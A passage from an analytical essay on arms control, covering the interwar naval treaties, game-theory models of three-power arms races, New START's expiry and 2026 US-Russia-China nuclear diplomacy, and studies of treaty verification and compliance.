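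The older man overruled him but died in August 1923. In February of that year, Japan had adopted a new defence policy that named the United States as the main enemy and called a clash inevitable "sooner or later". The treaty also created opponents within the navy, where the cuts left many junior officers bitter. The naval academy's 1922 entering class was less than a fifth the size of the 1921 class.

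The two groups fought over the London treaty in 1930. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi pushed it through despite opposition from the naval staff, whose supporters accused him of infringing the emperor's right to command the armed forces. In November a nationalist shot him, and he died the following year. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in May 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. By 1934 the navy minister had forced many of the treaty's supporters into retirement.

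Japan's wider aims had changed as well. Jervis notes that a country short of raw materials may try to seize them to secure its wartime supplies, and he partly explains Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia this way. The Depression made the problem seem more urgent. A ratio of 60 or 70 per cent could be enough to keep the Americans away from Japan's home waters, but protecting the conquest of East Asia required a larger navy. MacDonald told the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure". He was probably sincere, but by then Japan's leaders were thinking about much more than the safety of their own islands.

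In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit for all three navies. Britain and the United States refused, and on 29 December Japan gave its two years' notice of withdrawal. It walked out of a last conference in London in January 1936. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps), which the United States, Britain and France signed that March, mainly committed them to exchange information and accept some limits on the size of ships. The tonnage limits expired on 31 December 1936. Britain laid down two battleships the next day, and in November 1937 Japan began the *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was almost twice the old limit.

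A government that secretly violates a treaty hopes for T, but one that gives two years' notice of withdrawal can expect its rivals to arm too. It is therefore choosing P over R, unless it is bluffing or has misjudged them. Japan's navy seems to have misjudged. In 1928 an internal committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo had advised that the treaty suited Japan because it limited the navies of two much richer countries. The committee proved right. Congress voted in 1940 to enlarge the American navy by about 70 per cent, and Japanese planners then calculated that their own fleet would fall to about 30 per cent of the American fleet's size by 1944, which gave them a reason to fight sooner.

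### Whether the treaties were worth having

The treaties stopped a battleship race for about fifteen years, but it is uncertain how much money this saved. Thomas Buckley, another contributor to Goldstein and Maurer, finds that American naval spending stayed near $350 million a year throughout the 1920s, partly because the navy spent on aircraft and carriers what it might have spent on battleships. But without the treaty, it would also have had to finish and man the ships of the 1916 program. Maurer judges that the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race it replaced.

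Sceptics such as Bruce Berkowitz reply that legislatures would have stopped paying for battleships in any case. Maurer points out that Lloyd George had twice failed to get a naval agreement in 1919, and that almost everyone went to Washington expecting a deal that let the Americans finish their programme. Maurer's argument is stronger, at least for the early 1920s, since both Britain and Japan were ready to build more if the talks failed.

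The treaties had a mixed effect on relations between the powers. Nomura's committee thought that Japan and the United States had got on much better since 1922, but Britain and the United States quarrelled bitterly over cruisers, and many Japanese officers took the ratio as a national insult.

The critics' main charge, that the treaties left Britain and the United States too weak to deter Japan, is hard to sustain for the United States. Three presidents in a row chose not to build the navy up to the limits, so the limits did not hold it back. In 1939, more than two years after the ban on Pacific fortifications had lapsed, the House of Representatives still refused to pay for harbour works on Guam. The treaties may have made such neglect seem acceptable, as Harold and Margaret Sprout argued in 1940 when they wrote that the democracies had been slow to give up hope.

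The charge is stronger in Britain's case, especially against the 1930 treaty. Britain's senior admiral, David Beatty, had warned in 1921 that idle shipyards would lose the capacity to build large warships, and by the late 1930s shortages of armour plate and heavy guns were slowing British rearmament. The 1922 treaty would have let Britain start replacing its old battleships in 1931, but in 1930 it agreed to wait until 1937, giving up six years of building just as Japan was turning hostile. A government cutting its budget in the Depression might not have used those years, however.

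## Arms competition among three nuclear powers

The naval treaties limited three main rivals at once. The treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, from SALT I to New START, limited only Washington and Moscow, because no other country had enough warheads to upset the balance between them. China's buildup is changing that. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that there had never been a three-way arms race, only sets of two-way ones. In *Multilateral Arms Races*, Zagare (2021) cites the naval race that ended at Washington in 1922 as a counterexample and uses game theory to analyze how a third state changes an arms race.

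### A three-player prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that each state that restrains creates a benefit of 2, such as a lower risk of war, which all three states share equally. It also bears a cost of 1 by itself. State A's payoffs are then:

| | Both others restrain | One other restrains | Neither restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| **A arms** | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Whatever B and C do, A's payoff is a third of a point higher if it arms. The same is true for B and C, so all three arm and get 0, although each would have got 1 if none had armed.

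If only A and B restrain, each gets 1/3, which is better than 0. In general, let r be the ratio of the benefit to the cost, here 2. A group of m states out of n gains by restraining, even if nobody else does, when m is greater than n/r. For two states out of three, r must be above 1.5. But A could get 2/3 by arming while B restrained, so A and B face a prisoner's dilemma between themselves.

Repeated play can solve that dilemma, as it can between two states on their own. Suppose that everyone in an agreement arms for ever once any member arms. The table shows how patient the members must be if the benefit stays at 2 and restraint becomes more expensive:

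| Cost of restraint | r | Lowest δ if two restrain and the third arms | Lowest δ if all three restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.25 | 1.60 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 1.4 | 1.43 | No deal | 0.55 |

This is close to the American argument for including China. When China had a couple of hundred warheads, restraint towards Russia put the United States at little disadvantage. That disadvantage grows as China builds more, until a two-power treaty is no longer worth having, even though a three-power treaty still would be.

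A three-power treaty is harder to enforce, however. If C cheats and A arms in response, A also harms B, which has done nothing wrong. B may then arm against A.

Zagare also describes how an agreement between two states could expand to include a third. While A and B restrain and C arms, the three payoffs total 2. If C joined, they would total 3, so A and B could offer C as much as 5/3 and still have 2/3 each, twice what they had before. Zagare sees something like this at Washington in 1922, where Britain and the United States agreed first and then made concessions to Japan. But the last state to join gets the best terms, which gives each state a reason to wait. Concessions on weapons are also harder to divide than money.

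The model assumes that each state sees both of the others as possible enemies, which describes the present rivalry poorly. Russia and China are partners, and Gulf Today (2026) reported that in May 2026 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly condemned American nuclear policy as irresponsible. If neither is building mainly against the other, the competition is closer to two linked races, one between the United States and Russia and the other between the United States and China. Huntington's view may fit this case better than it fitted 1922.

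### Why three states can't all match the other two

American planners worry about having to deter Russia and China at the same time. They could respond by insisting on as many warheads as both countries have together, much as Britain decided in 1889 that its navy should equal the next two largest combined.

Only one of three nuclear-armed states can have an arsenal at least as large as the other two combined. If all three have x warheads, each faces 2x, so none meets this standard. Two states can't both meet it with unequal arsenals either. Suppose A, B and C have a, b and c warheads. If A insists that a ≥ b + c and B insists that b ≥ a + c, adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2c, so C must have no warheads.

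The problem remains even if Russia asks only for equality with the United States. If each of them has 1,550 warheads and China has 600, the United States needs 2,150 to match the other two combined. Once it has them, Russia follows, and the United States then needs 2,750. Each round adds 600 warheads to both the American and Russian arsenals, although China has added none. The three demands would be compatible only if each state were satisfied with half of what the other two had together.

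States can be safe without matching their rivals' combined arsenals, though. In Fearon's model, an attacker needs m times as many weapons as the defender to succeed. If m is above 2, three equal arsenals are safe even when two of the states attack together. Submarines that an enemy can't find keep m high, while accurate missiles aimed at silos lower it. In 2023 the Biden administration said the United States didn't need to outnumber its rivals combined to deter them.

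How many warheads the United States needs depends partly on what it plans to target. When a rival builds more missiles, the United States needs more warheads to destroy those missiles, but not to destroy the rival's cities. China has built about 320 silos in three new missile fields. Aiming two warheads at each would take about 640, or about two-fifths of what the United States could deploy under New START. A congressional commission concluded in October 2023 that American forces had to allow for combined aggression by Russia and China, and recommended preparing to deploy more warheads.

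### New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. The treaty allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and to have up to 800 launchers and bombers in all, including those not in use. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The limits did not cover short-range weapons or warheads in storage.

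Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The two governments also exchanged lists of their missiles and bombers twice a year and told each other when individual weapons moved or changed status. Both met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. In 2021 Joe Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed.

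By then inspections had stopped because of the Covid pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, arguing that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling to the United States. It then called off a meeting to discuss the problem, and in January 2023 the United States declared Russia in violation.

On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He complained that the United States wanted to inspect Russian bomber bases while helping Ukraine to attack them, and said that any future limits must take account of British and French weapons. Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits but stopped sending data. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in return. This was a fairly exact use of tit-for-tat, but it did not bring Russia back. American officials later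 judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but they could no longer send inspectors to check.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea. But on 4 February 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was "impossible" without China (Kimball, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, 2026). The treaty expired the next day. Trump wrote on social media that the two countries should work on a new agreement instead of extending the old one (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026).

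Putin's offer included no inspections, so accepting it would have meant relying on satellites and intelligence for a year. That was a small risk, because neither side could have loaded enough extra warheads in that time to escape retaliation. Refusing it gained the United States little, unless it planned to load more warheads immediately. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said later in February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. If both do so, the limits survive as an informal bargain of the kind Downs and Rocke studied, in which each side relies on its own estimate of what the other has deployed.

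### How large the three arsenals are

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, estimated the three countries' usable warheads at the start of 2025 as follows:

| | Usable warheads | Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases |
|---|---|---|
| **Russia** | 4,309 | 1,718 |
| **United States** | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| **China** | 600 | 24 |

The deployed figures are above 1,550 mainly because SIPRI counts individual weapons at bomber bases. According to Kommersant, Trump said in October 2026 that the United States had the largest arsenal and Russia the second largest, but SIPRI and CNA's *Trump says he is talking to Russia and China about denuclearisation* (2026) both give Russia the largest stockpile.

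The American figure is the most reliable, since the government released an exact count of 3,748 warheads for September 2023. Russia publishes no total for its stockpile, and China publishes almost nothing. Analysts estimate China's arsenal by counting launchers in satellite photographs, guessing how many warheads go with each, and checking the result against the amount of plutonium and enriched uranium China is likely to have made. The estimate depends heavily on those guesses, because the 320 new silos would need 320 warheads if each missile carried one and 960 if each carried three, and some silos may be empty.

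Nobody seriously disputes that China's nuclear arsenal has grown. SIPRI's estimate rose from 350 warheads at the start of 2022 to 600 at the start of 2025. Growth may have slowed since. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that the arsenal had stayed in the low 600s through 2024, and *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) still puts it at "more than 600". American officials nevertheless continue to forecast over 1,000 by 2030. SpaceWar reported that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, repeated the forecast in February 2026. Growing from 600 warheads in mid-2024 to 1,000 by 2030 would require adding about 70 a year, which is slower than the growth SIPRI reported from 2022 to 2025.

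Trump has gone further, saying that China could reach the American level in five years. To match the whole American stockpile, China would have to add about 620 warheads a year, roughly six times its fastest recent pace. To match only the deployed American warheads, it would have to add about 230 a year and deploy every warhead it already has. Even this smaller goal seems unlikely by 2031.

### What each government wants

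American officials complain mainly that New START constrained the United States while China built freely, and that it did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which greatly outnumber America's. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that DiNanno, a State Department official, called this gap an "intolerable disadvantage". He wanted the next agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growth. He added that the United States could deploy reserve warheads if the president ordered it. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said at the Hudson Institute that China claimed to want no arms race but disclosed almost nothing that would confirm it.

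China replies that its arsenal is far smaller and that it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In August 2025 it called three-way disarmament talks unreasonable. Traditionally, it has insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will join. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that on the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump said China would ask whether he was willing to give up 2,000 weapons. That cut would leave the United States with 1,700 and Russia, if it did the same, with about 2,300. China would still have far fewer than either, but if its arsenal grew to 1,000, the American lead would shrink from about six to one to less than two to one.

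China's secrecy has a military purpose, so it creates the kind of obstacle Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspections that reveal where some warheads are would do little harm to a state with 4,000, but they are more dangerous for a state with 600, most of them stored away from their missiles. Beijing may also hope to get better terms by waiting until its arsenal is larger.

Russia says it wants to talk, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) notes that Moscow has made progress conditional on a change in American support for Ukraine. Russia also wants any new framework to cover missile defences and the arsenals of Britain (225 warheads, according to SIPRI) and France (290). Both countries are American allies, so Moscow adds their weapons to America's for the same reason that Washington adds China's to Russia's.

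The United States and Russia can't both have parity if each counts other countries' warheads along with its rival's. The United States would need 600 more warheads than Russia to match Russia and China together, while Russia would need 515 more than the United States to match the United States, Britain and France together. Neither government has formally demanded this, but each cites those other countries' weapons as a reason not to accept equal limits for the United States and Russia alone.

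### The Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a shield against missiles of every kind, including those of Russia and China. Earlier presidents had built defences against a few missiles from North Korea or Iran and relied on retaliation to deter the larger powers. Trump later named the project the Golden Dome, put its cost at 175 billion dollars and said it would be ready within three years. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty banned while it was in force. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that the orbiting interceptors alone could cost between 161 and 542 billion dollars over 20 years.

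Interceptors in low orbit circle the earth in about an hour and a half, so at any moment only a few are close enough to hit a missile just after launch. The United States would need a very large number of them to stop even a small salvo, and Russia or China could respond by firing more missiles at once.

A limited missile defence is a greater threat to China than to Russia. Suppose each deploys every warhead it can, 600 for China and 1,550 for Russia, and an American first strike destroys 90 per cent, leaving China with 60 and Russia with 155. A defence that can stop 100 warheads would stop all of China's but only 100 of Russia's, so 55 would get through. China would need more than 1,000 warheads before the strike to be sure that any got through. Chinese planners can make this calculation even if they doubt that the defence will work, because they must decide now what to build for the 2030s.

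American officials reply, correctly, that China's buildup began before the Golden Dome. Construction of the silo fields was visible by 2021. But the United States had left the ABM Treaty two decades earlier, and Chinese officials had worried about American missile defence ever since. The Golden Dome is therefore more useful for explaining why the buildup may be hard to stop than why it started.

### The explosion alleged in June 2020

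DiNanno (2026) delivered *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control* to the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva the day after New START expired. He accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields of hundreds of tonnes. American officials said China had muffled the explosion by decoupling. China denied the accusations.

The test-ban organisation said one of its stations, in Kazakhstan, had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart at the time, but they were too weak to show what had caused them. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) gives the alleged size of the explosion as 10 tons. If that is its apparent size rather than its true size, a well-built cavity could have hidden an explosion of up to about 700 tons. The tremors could also have come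 from something other than a nuclear test, and Washington has not published whatever other evidence it has.

The accusation matters for arms control whether or not it is true. In October 2025, Trump had already ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Croucher notes that a senior American official has not ruled out a full underground test, which would be the country's first since 1992. China has tested far fewer weapons than the United States, so it would probably learn more from a new round of testing.

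American and Chinese officials met quietly in the autumn of 2026 to discuss the testing charge. CNN reported that China had suggested visits to each other's weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had made no such proposal. In May the United States, Britain and France had proposed talks among the five recognised nuclear powers on better ways to detect small tests. At a UN event on 8 October, however, Yeaw argued that the monitoring system of the 1996 test-ban treaty was not fit to verify a ban on explosions of every size. Several diplomatic observers called the presentation as a whole confrontational. Visits to test sites might help with future suspicions, though they would reveal little about an event six years earlier.

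### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Putin met for about 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. The statement they issued, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. Three are about reform of the United Nations, supplies of fuel, and the limits of international courts. In the fourth, the leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

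They set no date, agenda or level for the dialogue. The text does not cover the size of arsenals, a successor to New START, missile defence or testing. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1985 on the sentence about nuclear war. All five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, when they also named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. The Shenzhen declaration leaves out that goal. Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

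In remarks published before the meeting, Xi called for the complete prohibition and eventual destruction of nuclear weapons, but did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia cut first. The omission, which the Arms Control Association points out, might be a hint of flexibility or a host's courtesy to his guests. Before 2026, Chinese and American officials had last held arms control talks in November 2023. China refused to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan, so a regular dialogue would be a change.

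The first signs were discouraging. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well. Kommersant reported that he also thought it rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of arms were appearing. The same day, Trump cast doubt on whether the United States would cut its arsenal (Abdalla, 2026, *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision*). On 25 November Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov told Russian journalists that diplomats would continue the discussion but had not scheduled any three-way consultations, Life.ru reported.

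### Proposals for a freeze

In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, proposes that the three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Meanwhile, the United States and Russia would negotiate a successor to New START.

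A freeze needs no agreement on ratios, so governments could start one quickly. But satellites would not detect warheads added to existing missiles, and the United States would give up the most by agreeing not to add them. It has about 400 Minuteman missiles with one warhead each, and putting three on half of them would alone add 400 warheads. China could fill empty silos without other governments being sure it had done so.

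A freeze at today's numbers would also require China to accept a permanently smaller arsenal just as it was catching up. In China's view, this would reward the countries that built the most weapons. A freeze between the United States and Russia alone looks more realistic, although they came close to one in October 2020 and failed to agree on how to verify it.

### Limits with an escape clause

The United States and Russia could instead agree on new limits for themselves, with a right to exceed them if China passed a stated number of missiles or warheads. The London naval treaty of 1930 had a similar clause, which let any of its three main members build more if construction by an outsider threatened its security, and let the other two then increase in proportion. The treaty of 1936 also let its members exceed its limits on ship size in response to an outsider. In 1938, after Japan refused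 to say how large its new battleships were, Britain, the United States and France raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and kept the rest of the treaty.

This approach doesn't need China's consent, and it would let the United States respond to China without abandoning the whole agreement. In Zagare's terms, it limits the losses from restraint, so a deal between two states can remain worthwhile for longer.

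The difficulty is deciding what happens after a country uses the escape clause. If the United States adds 400 warheads in response to China, and Russia may then add 400 too, the United States is no stronger relative to the two combined than before. If Russia may not match the increase, it has little reason to sign. The trigger should be something satellites can count, such as loaded silos or missile submarines, because disputes over China's warhead total could otherwise destroy the agreement. Even with these problems, a two-power treaty with an escape clause seems more achievable than a three-power treaty. The main obstacle is that the Trump administration has so far rejected any limits that don't include China.

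### Different limits for different states

Each government worries most about weapons that it has few of itself, so the three could trade limits on different weapons. The United States could limit its orbiting interceptors, Russia its short-range warheads and China its silo-based missiles. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 included a similar trade, in which Japan accepted a limit on its fleet and the United States and Britain accepted limits on their bases in the Pacific.

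Such a bargain avoids the need to agree on equal numbers of weapons, but the three powers would have no common unit for judging whether it was fair. Verification would also be uneven, since China's silos are in plain view while Russia's short-range warheads are in storage. An interceptor in orbit may look much like any other satellite, which puts it in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone".

The same rule can also affect countries differently. In April 2026 France's foreign minister put a moratorium on making nuclear material for weapons on the agenda of talks among the five recognised nuclear powers. The United States, Russia, Britain and France stopped making it long ago and have large stocks, so a moratorium would mainly restrict China. China has refused to commit to one and would presumably want something in return, such as limits on the Golden Dome.

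The three powers can take smaller steps without settling any of this. Before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative suggested that the United States and China agree to warn each other of ballistic missile tests. Both already have such an agreement with Russia, and in September 2024 China notified Washington before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific.

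## How often agreements are made and how much they restrain

Most rival powers, most of the time, have no agreement limiting their weapons. Vaynman lists about 225 agreements since 1713, or roughly three every four years worldwide, which makes arms control agreements only a little more common than wars between states.

### Counting agreements

The number of agreements depends on the definition. Vaynman counts any written agreement in which current or potential adversaries accept rules limiting their weapons or military activities. This includes bargains between equals, such as the INF Treaty, as well as demilitarised zones and the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed on Germany. *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, describes a second collection. The centre first released it in 2024. It starts in 1817 and now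 has 128 agreements.

Neither total shows how often rivals could have reached an agreement and didn't. If ten pairs of rivals each have five kinds of weapon they might limit, 50 agreements are possible. If they sign five, a list of signed agreements leaves out the other 45. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, fills part of this gap by listing every agreement proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect. That list still omits ideas that governments dropped before proposing them.

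Most agreements have weak arrangements for checking compliance, or none. Using the Uppsala data, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) finds no oversight in nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements. In another third or so, the parties report on themselves or can only raise concerns with each other. About a quarter have some form of verification. The share with inspections must be smaller, because the paper counts the SALT agreements, which relied on satellites, as verified. Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, count 99 verification mechanisms in 33 agreements, while Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, find the same 99 in 31.

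In 58 of the 61 bilateral treaty mechanisms, the two states check on each other themselves. In treaties with more members, an international body does the checking in almost half the cases.

Tefera and colleagues count 17 verified agreements from the 1990s, more than half the total, and none from the 2000s. American policy may explain part of that gap, since the George W. Bush administration usually preferred unilateral or ad hoc measures to formal treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023). Tefera and colleagues say in one place that verification needs mutual trust, and in another that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from cheating and no other way to detect it. These explanations are hard to reconcile, and the second fits the INF Treaty better.

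Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START scored highest, at 59, followed by New START (57), the INF Treaty (54) and the Iran nuclear deal (49). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. The scores depend heavily on the number of separate verification mechanisms, which favours long and detailed treaties. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17, although its leading members may inspect any station on the continent at any time.

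Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, found no significant link between the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement and how many of its signatories had failed to ratify it. If anything, slightly fewer had failed to ratify agreements with more mechanisms. But strict verification could still put governments off, because a government that can't tolerate inspectors will usually object before it signs, as the transparency–security trade-off implies, so it never appears among the signatories.

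### The 40 per cent estimate

Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Their cases are the conflict over Iraq's weapons after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. They essentially divided what the rivals spent during those races by what all countries spent in all years, using annual spending figures from the National Military Capabilities dataset, adjusted for inflation.

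The world economy has grown so much that recent decades dominate such a sum, and most of the 40 per cent must come from the Cold War. Soviet spending is the least certain part of that figure. Coe and Vaynman's appendix cites a 1978 CIA estimate that military spending took 11 to 13 per cent of Soviet national output, and later estimates by independent scholars of 15 to 17 per cent. The midpoint of the later range implies a Soviet military budget a third larger than the midpoint of the CIA's.

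These were big cases, but the figure doesn't show that fear of inspections caused 40 per cent of the world's arming. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the problem is common enough to explain a substantial portion of the failures. Military budgets also pay for soldiers' wages and for wars such as those in Korea and Vietnam, which a missile treaty would not have prevented. And agreements would have reduced arming without ending it. Suppose they could have saved a quarter of the money in all three cases, and that the trade-off was the decisive obstacle half the time. The trade-off would then have cost 5 per cent of world military spending (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5), which is still about $135 billion a year at the 2016 level of $2.7 trillion.

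### Why high compliance may mean little

States keep most of the treaties they sign. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that violations usually come from vague wording, delays or a lack of administrative capacity, and rarely from a decision to cheat. If so, clarifying the terms and helping states carry them out should improve compliance more than threats would.

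George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with treaties because they mainly sign ones that require what they would have done anyway. They defined a treaty's depth as how much it changes what states would have done without it. A deeper treaty offers larger gains but also a stronger temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement.

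In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose a treaty makes each of two rivals cut its forces by x below what it would otherwise have built, where x is between 0 and 1. Each state gains 2x from its rival's cut and loses x² from its own, so each nets 2x − x² if both comply. A state that cheats avoids the x² loss for one period. Under a grim trigger, where one violation ends cooperation permanently, a state complies if its discount factor δ, the weight it gives next period's payoff relative to this period's, is at least x/2.

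| Depth of the treaty (x) | Gain to each if both comply | Gain from cheating once | Lowest δ at which both comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Two very impatient governments with δ = 0.1 could sustain a treaty no deeper than 0.2. They would comply perfectly and get 0.36 each, about a third of what the best treaty would give them. Judging the treaty only by compliance would make it look more successful than it was.

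The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, where no government seems to have had serious plans to put them. Other treaties attract mainly the states they affect least. Tefera and colleagues count 111 signatories of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. These do not include the United States, Russia or China, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons in their war. Tefera and colleagues think the treaty has nevertheless damaged the reputation of countries that use cluster munitions. That is possible, but it evidently didn't stop Russia or Ukraine from using them.

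The ABM Treaty is a good example for scholars who argue that treaties have real effects. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would allow the United States to test space-based missile defences that used new technology. Many senators objected, and in 1987 Congress restricted funding to tests that the traditional reading allowed. The treaty kept the administration from running tests it plainly wanted to run, because domestic opponents could appeal to the text.

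A treaty can also be useful without changing the rival's behaviour. Suppose a rival has 1,500 warheads and would have kept 1,500 anyway. If intelligence can only narrow the number to between 1,200 and 1,800, a cautious planner prepares for 1,800. If inspections narrow it to between 1,450 and 1,550, the planner can prepare for 250 fewer. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's definition, the treaty has no depth for the rival, but it has still reduced the pressure on the planner's country to build.

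### Measuring against what states would have built

A treaty's effect is the difference between what a state built and what it would have built without the treaty. If a country with 100 missiles would have expanded to 140 but a treaty holds it to 120, the treaty has prevented 20 missiles even though the arsenal grew. If the country would have cut its force to 80 anyway, a treaty limiting it to 90 has prevented none.

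Nobody can observe what would have happened without an agreement, so researchers need a substitute, such as a forecast made beforehand. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, six to 16 fewer than he warned. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because American alliances and threats also discouraged some countries. Kennedy was also arguing for a test ban, which gave him a reason to stress the danger.

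Another approach compares members of a treaty with similar countries outside it. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu did this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the greater willingness of countries with little interest in these weapons to join. However, only about 20 countries have ever seriously sought nuclear weapons, so a few doubtful cases could greatly affect the result.

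This correction can change the answer. In the best-known test outside arms control, Beth Simmons found that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions were less likely to impose them. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that much of this difference existed before the countries accepted the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared more closely matched countries and still found that accepting the rule had an effect.

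For treaties between two rivals there is no large group to compare, but the timing of changes can help. The United States and Russia declared these numbers of deployed warheads under New START, which limited each to 1,550 from February 2018:

| | February 2011 | September 2016 | February 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 1,800 | 1,367 | 1,350 |
| **Russia** | 1,537 | 1,796 | 1,444 |

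Russia was already below the limit when the treaty took effect, so it initially had no cuts to make. But by 2016 it was deploying new missiles faster than it retired old ones and had gone almost 250 warheads above the limit. It then removed about 350 warheads in 17 months. Some of the old missiles were probably due for retirement, but the timing suggests that the deadline mattered. The United States cut 450 warheads and ended 200 below the limit, so the limit can't have forced the last 200 of those cuts.

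### Why the superpower arsenals shrank

In 1986 the United States had 23,317 nuclear warheads in its stockpile, according to declassified government figures, and outside analysts think the Soviet Union had about 40,000. SIPRI estimates that by 2025 the American stockpile had fallen by 84 per cent and the Russian one by 89 per cent.

The American figures are exact enough to show when the cuts came:

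| | Fall in the US stockpile | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| **1986–1991** | 4,309 | The INF Treaty and the end of the Cold War |
| **1991–1994** | 8,029 | Withdrawal of short-range weapons; START signed but not yet in force |
| **1994–2003** | 952 | START in force |
| **2003–2009** | 4,914 | President George W. Bush's decision to halve the stockpile; the Moscow Treaty |
| **2009–2023** | 1,365 | New START |

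Two-thirds of the fall came in the second and fourth periods, when the United States was mostly acting unilaterally. The fall was smallest in the years when it carried out START. START limited deployed weapons, and the United States could store the warheads it removed. The Moscow Treaty also didn't require either side to destroy warheads.

Comparing types of weapon also suggests that treaties were not the main cause of the reductions. No treaty has limited Russia's short-range warheads. Estimates for 1991 range from about 13,000 to 22,000, and Russia now has roughly 1,500, a fall of 88 to 93 per cent. Its deployed long-range warheads, which treaties did limit, fell by about 83 per cent from 1990. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because Russia had less use for short-range weapons after it left Central Europe. Still, if treaties had been the main cause, one would expect the weapons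 they covered to have fallen by more than the others.

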